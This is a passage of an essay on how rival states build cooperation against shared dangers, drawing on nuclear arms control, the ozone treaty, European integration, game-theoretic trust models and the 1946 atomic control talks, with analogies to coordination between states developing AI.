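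A need for such a system does not explain how states would create it. In a review of *Bounding Power*, Inoguchi (2008) complained that Deudney leaves the process unclear and asked how anyone would persuade nuclear states to give up their weapons. Craig adds that illiberal states would see the proposed order as American domination and reject it. Two governments can agree that they are equally vulnerable and still disagree about who should run the institution that protects them.

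Deudney is more persuasive on how beliefs about danger change. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024) describes how the American military paid for much of the research on the atmosphere and oceans, partly to track radioactive fallout and partly to learn how to fight in new environments. Scientists found in the 1970s that a large nuclear war could destroy much of the ozone layer, and calculated in the 1980s that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter" lasting several years, with disastrous effects on food production.

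Deterrence makes an attack suicidal only if the victim can strike back. An attack large enough to cause a nuclear winter would ruin the attacker even if it destroyed every enemy missile on the ground. Deudney calls this "Self Assured Destruction". In the table, this effect lowers the payoff for acting alone, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

Governments have not followed this reasoning very far. Deudney acknowledges that his school's views are not dominant, especially among thinkers close to states and militaries, and that much of the arms control built during and after the Cold War has unravelled since about 2000. One likely reason is that officials accept a nuclear war would be terrible but think deterrence makes one very unlikely. If a government thinks the chance is low enough, it can accept the risk of a war, however destructive that war would be.

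### Experts who carried an idea between rivals

A new belief about danger can change the game only if it reaches both governments. The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced one such case in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). In the late 1950s, a group of American strategists and scientists developed the theory that enemies could make each other safer by limiting certain weapons. Their most surprising claim was that missile defences could leave both sides less safe. If one side could shoot down most of the other's missiles, the other would build more, and in a crisis each might be tempted to fire first.

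Adler calls such a group an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. Some of its members entered the Kennedy administration. Members also presented their ideas at unofficial gatherings such as the Pugwash conferences to Soviet scientists, who had some access to their own leaders. When American officials argued against missile defences at the Glassboro summit in 1967, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin was indignant, because he thought defending one's people was plainly moral. Five years later, the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences.

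Ideas may not be the whole explanation, since missile defences were expensive and worked poorly, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that the Americans would build better ones. Still, these motives do not explain why both sides came to treat a defensive weapon as a threat to stability. Adler's case also counts against premise 3, that a shared norm needs an institution first. The conferences had no power to make rules or protect anyone who followed them, yet they helped spread an idea from one rival to the other.

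### Caring about a rival's survival

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) accepts Deudney's claim that war is becoming more damaging but thinks danger alone cannot unite states. Deterrence makes the danger bearable, so a state may prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up its sovereignty. Each state may also trust the others too little to submit first, which is the problem with Hobbes's covenant. Wendt therefore thinks states' identities have to change, as well as the damage they face from war.

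Wendt expects a world state to emerge because people and states want recognition as well as safety. Recognising others means accepting that they have standing and that one may not treat them however one likes. In his theory, states begin as enemies, learn to respect each other's sovereignty, then give up war, then defend each other, and finally place organised violence under the control of a common authority. Increasingly damaging wars push them out of each early stage. He guessed that a world state would emerge within a century.

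The crucial step is for states to go from leaving each other alone to defending each other. Suppose states A and B have a peaceful border, and C threatens to conquer B. A has an interest in helping B, because it would otherwise have C as a hostile neighbour. Wendt thinks that states that "think like a team" in this way will survive more often than others, and that the habit will therefore spread.

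In this example, A still acts out of self-interest. It wants B as a buffer, and would have no such reason to help a state on the other side of the world. Wendt's argument works only if the habit of helping leads A to value helping B for its own sake. That happens among people, and perhaps among close allies, but his example does not show that it must.

If the danger were large, though, a little concern for its rival would be enough to make a state prefer restraint when the rival restrains. Suppose each state adds to its own payoff a fraction of what the other gets. With the original payoffs, that fraction must be at least two-thirds before a state would match its rival's restraint in a single round. In the second row of the table, where building alone leaves the rival with −10, about 15% is enough. At 20%, building alone is worth 3 to a state and joint restraint is worth 3.6. The state would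 still need to be 5/6 sure that its rival will restrain, because caring about the rival makes cheating less tempting but doesn't remove the fear of being cheated.

Scholars often cite Wendt's article, but according to *New Thinking on an Old Dream*, none who cited it in the years after its publication explicitly endorsed it. His theory is particularly weak on catastrophic risks. He argues that states may return to war but will eventually recover and progress further. A war that left no functioning states would end the process he calls inevitable.

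### Danger in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether danger makes people cooperate when nobody can punish them. Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group paid in at least €120 altogether, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they all lost their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start.

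If everyone paid an equal share of €20, each student kept €20 for certain. A student who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep an average of €4 at a 90% risk of loss, €20 at 50%, and €36 at 10%. Five of the ten groups reached the target at 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%. The groups that failed at 90% narrowly missed the target. A high risk of loss clearly helped, but half of the groups facing a 90% risk still failed to secure an outcome everyone wanted, although all their members knew the odds.

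The students also knew exactly how much they needed to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this. Players in groups of ten could make non-binding proposals and pledges before contributing tokens. In one version, each group needed 150 tokens to prevent a loss of €15 per player, and most groups contributed enough. The results changed little when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But cooperation collapsed when the number of tokens needed could be anything from 100 to 200.

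Uncertainty about the threshold turns an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a single token then does much less to prevent disaster. A player's more expensive tokens were worth €1 each. If a group is about to contribute exactly 150 tokens and needs them all, a player who keeps one back saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 200, one more token within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, who also got back 5 cents for every token the group contributed. The ten players together gain €2 from each such token, but the player who contributes it gives up €1 and gains only 20 cents.

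Students risking a few euros may behave differently from governments risking their countries, but the mechanism does not depend on small stakes. Two governments may agree that some level of AI capability would be too dangerous to build, but have no idea what that level is. Each can then tell itself that one more step will probably be safe.

### The ozone layer

The best-known agreement on a shared danger had no clear threshold either. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them down and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

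The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community preferred to cap production capacity, which would have let its factories increase their output. Because negotiators could not agree, the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limits on CFCs. Its members promised to cooperate on research and monitoring, and agreed on a procedure for adding binding rules later. That May, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring.

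The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten extra years. The Antarctic discovery probably increased public alarm, but governments accepted these costly limits before scientists had established that CFCs were responsible. Confirmation came over the following months.

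They had unusually good reasons to. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in long-term benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that the United States would still gain about $1.4 trillion if it made the same cuts alone. These figures place the country in the bottom row of the table, where a state gains from restraint whatever others do.

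The CFC industry had less to lose than it first appeared. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American firms expected limits at home anyway, and preferred a treaty that would also bind their foreign competitors.

Poorer countries gained less from early cuts and could have left the work to others. The protocol discouraged this by restricting members' trade with non-members in CFCs and some products containing them. Such a rule becomes more powerful as membership grows. If staying out saves a country $10 million but costs it $1 million in lost trade for each member, it will stay out of a treaty with five members but join one with twenty. To avoid starting with too few members, the protocol came into force only once at least 11 states, with two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

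Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1990 to phase out the main CFCs completely, and set up a fund to help developing countries switch. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, and $240 million if China and India joined the protocol, which both had done by 1992. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

The Montreal Protocol is strong evidence that states can cooperate on a global danger without a world community or a powerful enforcer already in place. It is weaker evidence that danger alone is enough, because other conditions also favored cooperation. The largest economy gained even from acting alone, substitutes for the banned chemicals were on the way, and members could use trade to punish outsiders without hurting themselves much. A refrigerator works about as well with another coolant, but a government that wants a military lead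 over its rival has no harmless substitute for that lead.

### Does change require a crisis?

In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) argues that major changes in global institutions require a crisis. His examples include the League of Nations, the United Nations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the last of which he traces to the atomic bombings. He calls the Montreal Protocol an example of swift action but considers climate change more typical, since governments have struggled to act on a slow crisis despite a fairly clear scientific consensus. AI is developing fast, and he finds no consensus about it and even less will to coordinate.

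Crises came before new institutions in these cases, but the cases can't tell us how often a crisis produces one, because they leave out crises after which little changed. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work only in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, so the shock of the bombing did not lead directly to the agency.

A crisis may give states only a short time to act. The Spectator predicted in 1943 that some of the wartime alliance's unity would disappear once victory removed the common danger. Fagley thought the autumn of 1945 was the best time to agree on atomic controls, because the victors were still used to cooperating and only one of them had the bomb. He expected agreement to become harder with every month of delay.

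If change requires a catastrophe, it could come too late for a danger whose first catastrophe could be the last. The ozone case suggests that a frightening discovery can sometimes be enough, and so can a near miss. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended without a nuclear explosion, and within a year the superpowers had set up a direct communications link and signed the test ban. Chesterman notes that AI may have had a similar warning, since by mid-2026 concerns about cybersecurity were beginning to change attitudes after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities.

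Waiting for warnings is still risky. If one in ten serious incidents with a technology is a catastrophe and states act only after three incidents, the chance that at least one of the three is a catastrophe is about 27%. Governments can also draw the wrong conclusion from surviving. Deudney points to evidence that the Cuban crisis came much closer to nuclear use than people had thought, and that luck was central to avoiding it. An official who believes deterrence worked in 1962 has much less reason to want a new institution than one who believes both sides were lucky.

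## Can institutions be built up in small steps?

Two rivals that would never open every laboratory to inspectors might allow a visit to one. If the visit goes well, each has a little more reason to trust the other, perhaps enough to set up a small team that visits three. On this view, neither norms nor institutions have to come first, because a little trust is enough to start a weak institution, and its good record helps build the trust that a stronger one needs.

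Trust can grow quickly in this way. Suppose state A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is reliable, and that an unreliable B would break each promise half the time. A's confidence should rise to about 67% after B keeps one promise, 80% after two, and 89% after three. In the version of the race where building alone is also dangerous, A needed to be 83% sure of B before restraining itself, so three kept promises would be enough. But this assumes that an unreliable B would sometimes break small promises. If it would keep them all while it waited for a large one worth breaking, A would learn nothing and should stay at 50%.

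### Dividing one exchange into ten

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), imagined two donors who would each send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, and since both know this, they may never reach an agreement. Schelling proposed dividing the gift into small contributions, so that neither donor risks more than one at a time.

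Suppose each donor values every dollar that reaches the Red Cross at 75 cents, whoever gives it. If only one donor gives $1 million, that donor loses $250,000 and the other gains $750,000. If both give, each gains $500,000. Now suppose each donor gives the million in ten payments of $100,000, and stops for good once the other fails to pay.

| | Undivided exchange | Part 1 of 10 | Part 9 of 10 | Part 10 of 10 |
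|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gain from cheating | $250,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Later gains the cheat forfeits | $0 | $450,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Victim's loss on that part | $250,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

Cheating in any of the first nine parts is a bad idea for a donor who would otherwise have received the later gains. In the tenth part, neither donor has later gains to lose, so both keep their money. Expecting this, they may also keep their money in the ninth part, then the eighth, and so on back to the first, as can happen in any repeated game with a known last round.

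Dividing the exchange still helps, because it makes the last step small. Suppose a donor who breaks a promise suffers embarrassment as bad as losing $30,000. That is far too little to deter cheating in the undivided exchange, where cheating brings an extra $250,000. But it is enough to deter cheating on the last of the ten parts, where the gain is only $25,000, and once both donors expect to complete that part, they have a reason to complete the other nine. So the donors still need a norm or a reputation, but it can be about a tenth as strong. This is a good answer to the claim that a weak norm is useless because it never changes what anyone does.

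The parties can also design the last step so that cheating brings no gain. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recommends looking for terms that remove the incentive to cheat or make cheating automatically visible. He suggests, for example, that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make the island useless.

When the parties cannot divide the main issue, Schelling suggests negotiating minor ones for practice, so that each side can show that it understands the value of good faith. Past successful bargains also make it safer to propose another, because the other side is less likely to take the proposal as a sign of desperation. For this reason, he thought East and West should keep some minor disputes open for negotiation. If they settled everything except the final disposition of territory and weapons, they might find it harder to begin talking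 about that.

States can also cheat in small steps. Schelling points out that someone who faces one large threat can break the rule a little at a time, so that no single breach seems to justify carrying out the threat. A state might exceed a limit on computing power by 2%, then by another 2%, and its rival would be reluctant to abandon the whole treaty over either breach. Schelling's remedy is to match small breaches with small penalties, as when a donor government cuts its aid slightly each time the recipient misuses some of it. This works only if the rival can detect the small breaches and survive them.

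### Mitrany's practical bodies

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the political scientist David Mitrany proposed building world order gradually. Instead of drafting a world constitution, governments would set up separate international bodies for practical tasks, such as running railways, shipping or air routes. Each body would have only the members and powers its task required. Scheuerman quotes Mitrany's aim of "linking authority to a specific activity" instead of to a territory. A government could then give up control over one activity without having to settle the question of its sovereignty as a whole.

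Mitrany's strategy is known as functionalism, although he disliked grand designs so much that he denied having a theory. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, Mitrany (1948) wrote "I represent an anxiety" and complained that reformers would sooner fight over a theory than work together on a problem. He expected people to become attached to international bodies that were useful to them, and to develop common loyalties as a result.

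This approach appealed to Hans Morgenthau and other realists because it suggested how the world society they called for might begin. Scheuerman (2010) finds in *The (classical) Realist vision of global reform* that they supported radical reform only if reformers could build this society at the same time. Practical cooperation seemed to offer a way to do so, since officials who ran a service together would develop shared habits and interests. It might also create between states the overlapping ties that Morgenthau thought kept the peace within them. For example, two states that quarrelled in the shipping body might be allies in the aviation one.

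Morgenthau was still enthusiastic in 1965, when he lent his own well-worn copy of *A Working Peace System* to an activist who could not find one. The activist then arranged a new edition, and Morgenthau wrote in its introduction that the future of civilisation depended on whether the functional approach could overcome nationalism.

Critics usually say that Mitrany expected too much from common needs. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a largely sympathetic reassessment, says he ends up suggesting that debates among experts can resolve political conflicts. The history of the mail supports the critics. Germany, Britain and Russia helped to found an international postal union in 1874. It worked well, but it gave them no control over each other's armies, and forty years later Germany was at war with the other two.

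### Coal, steel and spillover

The founders of the European Coal and Steel Community chose industries much more closely tied to war. In May 1950, the French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Jean Monnet, the French official behind the plan, expected cooperation in one industry to lead to cooperation in others. E-IR, a website on international relations, describes the plan as integration "by stealth" by people who knew they could not create a United States of Europe quickly. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty in 1951. The treaty created a High Authority that could make binding decisions about the two industries.

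In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the political scientist Ernst Haas used this case to explain how one step leads to the next, a process he called spillover. Niemann and Schmitter (2009) describe in *Neofunctionalism* several pressures behind spillover that Haas and his colleague Leon Lindberg identified. A common market in coal and steel works badly unless governments also coordinate the transport that carries them. Companies and trade unions shift their lobbying to the new authority, and if they benefit from it, they may ask for further integration. The authority's officials gain from a wider mandate, so they look for deals in which each government gives way on one matter and gains on another.

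None of these people needs to start out loyal to Europe. Haas assumed that they pursue their own interests, which change as they learn what cooperation can do for them. He expected loyalty to the new centre to come from this experience. If he was right, premise 4 of the circle has the order wrong, because rivals can accept an institution first and come to share norms while using it.

The early record looked excellent. The six countries founded the European Economic Community and a common atomic energy body, Euratom, in 1957, and they completed their customs union ahead of schedule. Haas at first thought spillover was more or less automatic, and he predicted that a European political community would emerge within the Treaty of Rome's twelve-year transition period. But in 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew his ministers from the Community's meetings and paralysed it for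 about seven months.

Haas eventually gave up on the theory himself. In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration* (1976), he argued that such theories were becoming obsolete, partly because they assumed that governments made decisions in small, separate steps. He argued that since about 1968, European governments had become more aware of how their problems were connected and had tried to avoid piecemeal solutions. This is a serious problem for any gradual strategy, because a government that sees where a small step leads may refuse to take it.

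Integration picked up again in the mid-1980s, and in 2004 Haas wrote that the revised theory was "no longer obsolescent". The revised versions claim less than the original, and Niemann and Schmitter no longer treat spillover as automatic. They think it depends partly on whether the people in charge find the pressure for further steps compelling. Governments may also respond to a problem by creating separate bodies under their own control, muddling along with existing institutions, or withdrawing from earlier commitments.

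Defence was the hardest area to integrate. In 1952, the same six countries signed a treaty for a common European army, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. *E.B・ハースの統合論*, a Japanese study of Haas, cites the political scientist Kamo Takehiko, who concluded from this that cooperation on welfare does not easily replace the politics of defence and strategy. He thought small steps might be unable to lead from one to the other.

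Later events only partly bear him out. Once governments had decided to let people move freely within a single market, they needed common rules on visas, asylum and external borders, and they began to cooperate on policing. Governments would hardly have considered sharing these sensitive powers in 1951. But this took about four decades, and cooperation on defence still lagged behind. Similarly, rival states could agree on technical standards for AI or on handling laboratory accidents, and the bodies they set up could work well for years without their remit extending to any military programme.

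Europe is also weak evidence about how rivals begin to cooperate. Niemann and Schmitter accept that the theory cannot explain how integration began, and that it assumes developed economies and democratic governments. In 1950 the six had American protection and a common fear of the Soviet Union. West Germany was still under Allied occupation, so its leaders had good reason to exchange controls imposed by the victors for membership as equals.

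Even so, the sceptics underestimated what could follow. *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005) states that none of the major realists of Haas's day believed European unification could succeed. This is hard to reconcile with Scheuerman's report that Morgenthau described the process with growing enthusiasm in successive editions of his textbook. Perhaps Morgenthau admired the method but doubted that it would lead to full unification.

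### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963

Mitrany's and Monnet's plans both begin with an agreement, but the psychologist Charles Osgood wanted a method that a state could begin alone. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT). A state announces a small concession, invites the other side to respond in whatever way it chooses, and carries out the concession on schedule regardless of the answer. It makes a few more even if the other side does not reciprocate. If the other side does reciprocate, the concessions become larger. If it takes advantage, the state responds firmly and returns to smaller concessions.

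Throughout, the state keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against an attack. This is Osgood's answer to premise 1, which makes restraint depend on confidence in the rival. The state does not need much confidence, because it could still retaliate if it lost what it is offering.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that the superpowers had in effect tried this method in 1963. On 10 June, President Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming some Western broadcasts. It also dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and the United States dropped its objection to restoring Hungary's full status at the United Nations.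 The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would stop producing strategic bombers. On 20 June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link.

In July, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which their governments signed on 5 August. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In October, Kennedy approved a large sale of wheat to the Soviet Union. The sequence had slowed by the time he was assassinated in November.

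The timing fits Osgood's theory well, though it is not clear that Kennedy was following it, and other explanations also fit. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments eight months earlier, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which gave him a reason to want calm in the West. Negotiators had also been working since 1958 on the test ban they concluded in July 1963. The episode shows that enemies can exchange concessions without a formal bargain, but not how much the concessions themselves contributed.

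### When does a concession reassure?

Many of these concessions required little sacrifice. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and did not need another straight away. A hostile government could have made the same offer to get its rival to relax. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, a trustworthy state wants to cooperate if the other side will, and an untrustworthy state wants to exploit a rival that cooperates. A concession reassures the rival only if an untrustworthy state would not have made it.

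A simplified version uses the payoffs from the two original games. A state gets 3 if both states restrain their programmes, 1 if both build, and 0 if only it restrains. If only it builds, it gets 2 if it is trustworthy and 5 if it is not. Suppose the states restrain their programmes in two stages, with a share *s* of these payoffs at stake in the first stage and the rest in the second. A trustworthy state restrains itself in the first stage, and continues in the second only if the other state also restrained itself in the first. Each state thinks there is an even chance that the other is trustworthy.

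An untrustworthy state that builds from the start gets 5*s* + (1 − *s*) against a trustworthy rival and 1 against an untrustworthy one, an average of 1 + 2*s*. If it instead restrains itself in the first stage and builds in the second, it gets 3*s* + 5(1 − *s*) against a trustworthy rival and 1 − *s* against an untrustworthy one, an average of 3 − 1.5*s*. Pretending to be trustworthy is therefore better whenever *s* is below 4/7, or about 57%.

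If the first stage is only a tenth of the total, an untrustworthy state gets 2.85 from pretending to be trustworthy and 1.2 from building at once. Both kinds of state therefore restrain themselves in the first stage, and their restraint doesn't show which kind they are. If the first stage is 60% of the total, an untrustworthy state gets slightly more from building at once (2.2) than from pretending (2.1). A trustworthy state still gets more from restraint (1.7) than from building (1.3), so restraint is now good evidence of trustworthiness.

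This advice and Schelling's address different problems, though they look opposed. Small equal steps give even a selfish state a reason to keep cooperating, and its partner does not need to know what it wants. But the partner learns little from them about how that state would behave if the stakes suddenly became much larger. So a plan of ten similar steps may be safe, while a plan of nine easy steps followed by a decisive one depends on how the state behaves when the stakes are high, which the first nine steps did not test.

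Kydd's main example of reassurance that worked is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to invade Western Europe would have been giving up forces it needed. The Soviet Union could safely make these cuts because its nuclear weapons still protected it from attack.

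A state should look for concessions that do little harm to an honest state but would seriously harm a dishonest one. Admitting inspectors can be such a concession, because a government with no secret weapons programme has less to hide, though it may still lose commercial secrets or reveal military weaknesses.

### Sharing the water under Los Angeles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied a slower process in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Cities, companies and farms around Los Angeles pumped water from several underground basins, and by the middle of the twentieth century they were taking out more than flowed back in. In basins near the coast, falling water levels let in seawater, which could ruin the supply for everyone. Yet nobody wanted to cut back alone, because the law was unclear and a user that pumped less might end up with a smaller legal right to the water.

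The users began cooperating without an enforcer. In the coastal West Basin, they formed a voluntary association in 1946 and shared the cost of finding out how much water there was and who was taking it. Some of them had also started a lawsuit, and the court asked state engineers to study the basin. Once the users had a common set of facts, they could negotiate an interim agreement to limit their pumping, which took effect in 1955 after enough of them had signed. A final court judgment followed in 1961. An official called a watermaster then measured each user's pumping and published the results, so everyone could see whether the others were complying.

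Ostrom thought the order of the steps was important. The early ones required little of the users and were useful even if nothing came of the later ones. They also gave the users contacts and habits of working together that made larger institutions easier to build. A shared interest in the facts was enough for the first step, and she did not find that the users had begun with unusually strong norms.

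But unlike rival states, the users had courts above them. In the nearby Raymond Basin, all but one of the main parties agreed to reduce their pumping, and the court imposed the reduction on the one that refused. State law also let local voters create a public district that could tax pumping and use the money to refill the basins. Without these powers, a few holdouts might have led everyone else to increase their pumping again.

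Courts cannot be the whole explanation, though. Ostrom also described San Bernardino County, where users had the same state laws and courts but began with one agency covering thousands of square miles and several distinct basins. They failed to agree on limits, and the overpumping continued. The comparison suggests that starting small helped, but it cannot show whether starting small would have worked without courts.

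States can copy the first step, sharing information, more easily than the last, accepting limits. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer began with joint research, and an American–Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents would also begin with shared information. Such arrangements are easy to join because a government can leave without losing much. For the same reason, a government's regular attendance at meetings is weak evidence that it would accept limits.

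### Steps that are too weak or too slow

A weak agreement can do harm if people mistake it for a strong one. Governments may treat a rival's record of keeping easy promises as evidence that it would keep a hard one, and the public may stop pressing for more. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer described how American concern about nuclear weapons fell sharply after the 1963 test ban. He thought one reason was that the treaty made the danger seem smaller. Yet both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all the later ones underground. States did not finish negotiating a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

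This is not a reason to reject the 1963 treaty, which ended most of the fallout. The Soviet Union and the United States had failed for five years to agree on a complete ban, so without the treaty there would probably have been more tests in the atmosphere. A weak agreement is more dangerous when it leads a state to relax its defences than when it only achieves less than hoped. States can reduce that danger by keeping their defences until the other side has done something that a state planning to cheat would not do.

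A harder problem is that small steps take a long time. The West Basin users took fifteen years to get from an association to a final judgment, and they could survive a falling water table in the meantime. Rivals that need two years to negotiate, carry out and check each step would need twenty years for ten steps. If two governments expect one of them to build a decisive AI system within three years, they have time for only one step.

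An institution built up in small steps can fall behind a spreading technology even if every step succeeds. Suppose a treaty covers 10 of the world's 100 advanced laboratories and adds 5 every year, while the total number grows by 10% a year. The number of laboratories outside the treaty rises from 90 to 95 after one year and 101 after two.

Governments can speed things up by negotiating several steps in advance and agreeing on what will trigger each one, instead of starting new talks each time. The quick success of July 1963 depended on years of earlier work of this kind. Governments can also take the most urgent step first instead of the easiest, but that step usually requires the most trust. A state that skips the early steps again risks a large loss by relying on a rival whose promises it has never tested.

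## What happened in 1946 when states disagreed over the order of steps?

In January 1946, the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy for peaceful uses. Its mandate called for separate stages, each building the confidence that states needed for the next. The United States and the Soviet Union had both agreed to this wording, but for almost four years they could not agree on which stage came first. The Americans wanted to start with an institution, an international authority that would be working before they gave up their bombs. The Soviets wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs before anyone set up a system of control, which was closer to starting with a norm.

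### Control before disarmament

The American position began with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which five consultants wrote for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led them. The consultants did not think inspectors alone could control governments that ran their own atomic plants, because peaceful and military work used most of the same processes. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. This was close to what supporters of world government wanted, but limited to one industry.

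The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that no state could gain much by seizing those on its own soil. A seizure would also be an obvious warning to other states, and the consultants thought the state responsible would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat.

The consultants' first draft contained almost nothing about the transition. They thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the plan, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress. Acheson's committee insisted on stages. One member, the science administrator Vannevar Bush, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. The finished version put control of raw materials first and left most of the remaining timetable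 to negotiation, including the date when the United States would stop making bombs. The consultants wrote that if the plan collapsed along the way, the United States would still be "in a favorable position".

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the official proposal to the Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he kept the authority and added that violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no great power could veto in the Security Council. The United States would wait until the system of control was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and shared its know-how. He argued that states had already tried renouncing weapons without effective guarantees, and had failed.

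Baruch's demand on the veto reversed an earlier American position. In 1945, as Wu recounts, the United States had wanted a veto because it would not let others order its troops into war. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought the issue was meaningless because if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by declaring war, whatever the Security Council decided.

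### Disarmament before control

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a news report of the time from the National Library of New Zealand, adds that governments would have six months to pass laws against violations, so states would have to destroy their weapons before they had to have penalties in place. Gromyko also proposed a committee to study how to make sure states complied, but the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

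In July, he argued that a convention would impress peace-loving states and improve international relations, and that each state should punish violators within its own borders. According to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, another news report, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. A government secretly building a bomb would also be unlikely to prosecute itself.

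### What each side would have risked

Neither government published a full timetable, but the order of the main steps was clear enough to compare what each would have given and received.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| American plan: treaty takes effect | Gives some theoretical information; gets punishment without a veto | Gives up its veto on atomic punishments; gets the information and a promise about the bombs |
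| American plan: survey of uranium and thorium | Opens its mines; learns where Soviet uranium is | Reveals its deposits and admits foreign surveyors; learns about supplies elsewhere |
| American plan: authority takes over dangerous plants | Hands over plants that stay on American soil; gets assurance that nobody else is building a bomb | Ends its own bomb programme; gets a share in the authority's plants and research |
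| American plan: disposal of bombs | Gives up its bombs; gets nothing new | Gives nothing new; gets relief from the threat of American atomic attack |
| Soviet plan: ban takes effect | Promises not to make or use bombs; gets a Soviet promise it cannot check | Makes the same promise; gets an American one |
| Soviet plan: destruction within three months | Gives up its bombs; gets nothing new | Has no bombs to give up; gets relief from the threat of American atomic attack |
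| Soviet plan: control, if later talks agree on it | Opens its plants; gets whatever inspection the Soviet Union accepts | Admits some inspectors; keeps its veto |

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a review of the historical work on these talks, describes the early survey as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the plan after giving up very little. Wallace warned President Truman of this in July 1946. He said the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that under the plan they would have to show both at once. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

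The Soviets also had a military reason to worry, because a survey would have helped American planners, who were finding it very difficult to choose targets in the Soviet Union. If the plan then failed, the United States could build more bombs and would still know where the Soviet mines were.

Under the sequence Gromyko proposed, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way of knowing whether a Soviet programme was continuing. It would have kept the knowledge and experience to build more, but rebuilding would have taken time, and many American officials saw the bomb as their main protection for Western Europe against the Soviet army.

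An assurance game shows why both governments cared so much about who went first. In one version, a state gets 3 if both sides disarm, 2 if it cheats a rival that disarms, 1 if neither disarms and −10 if it disarms and its rival cheats. The state that moves first should disarm only if it is at least 85% sure that the other will follow, since 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*) must be at least 1. The state that moves second doesn't need this confidence because it has already seen what its rival did. Each government had proposed an order in which the other would have to move first.

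### The talks fail

In July 1946, Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. The same month, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific, which probably made its promise to give them up less convincing. The Commission asked a committee of scientists whether control was possible, and they found no technical reason to think it was impossible. Their finding did little to resolve the disagreement because they had deliberately left politics out.

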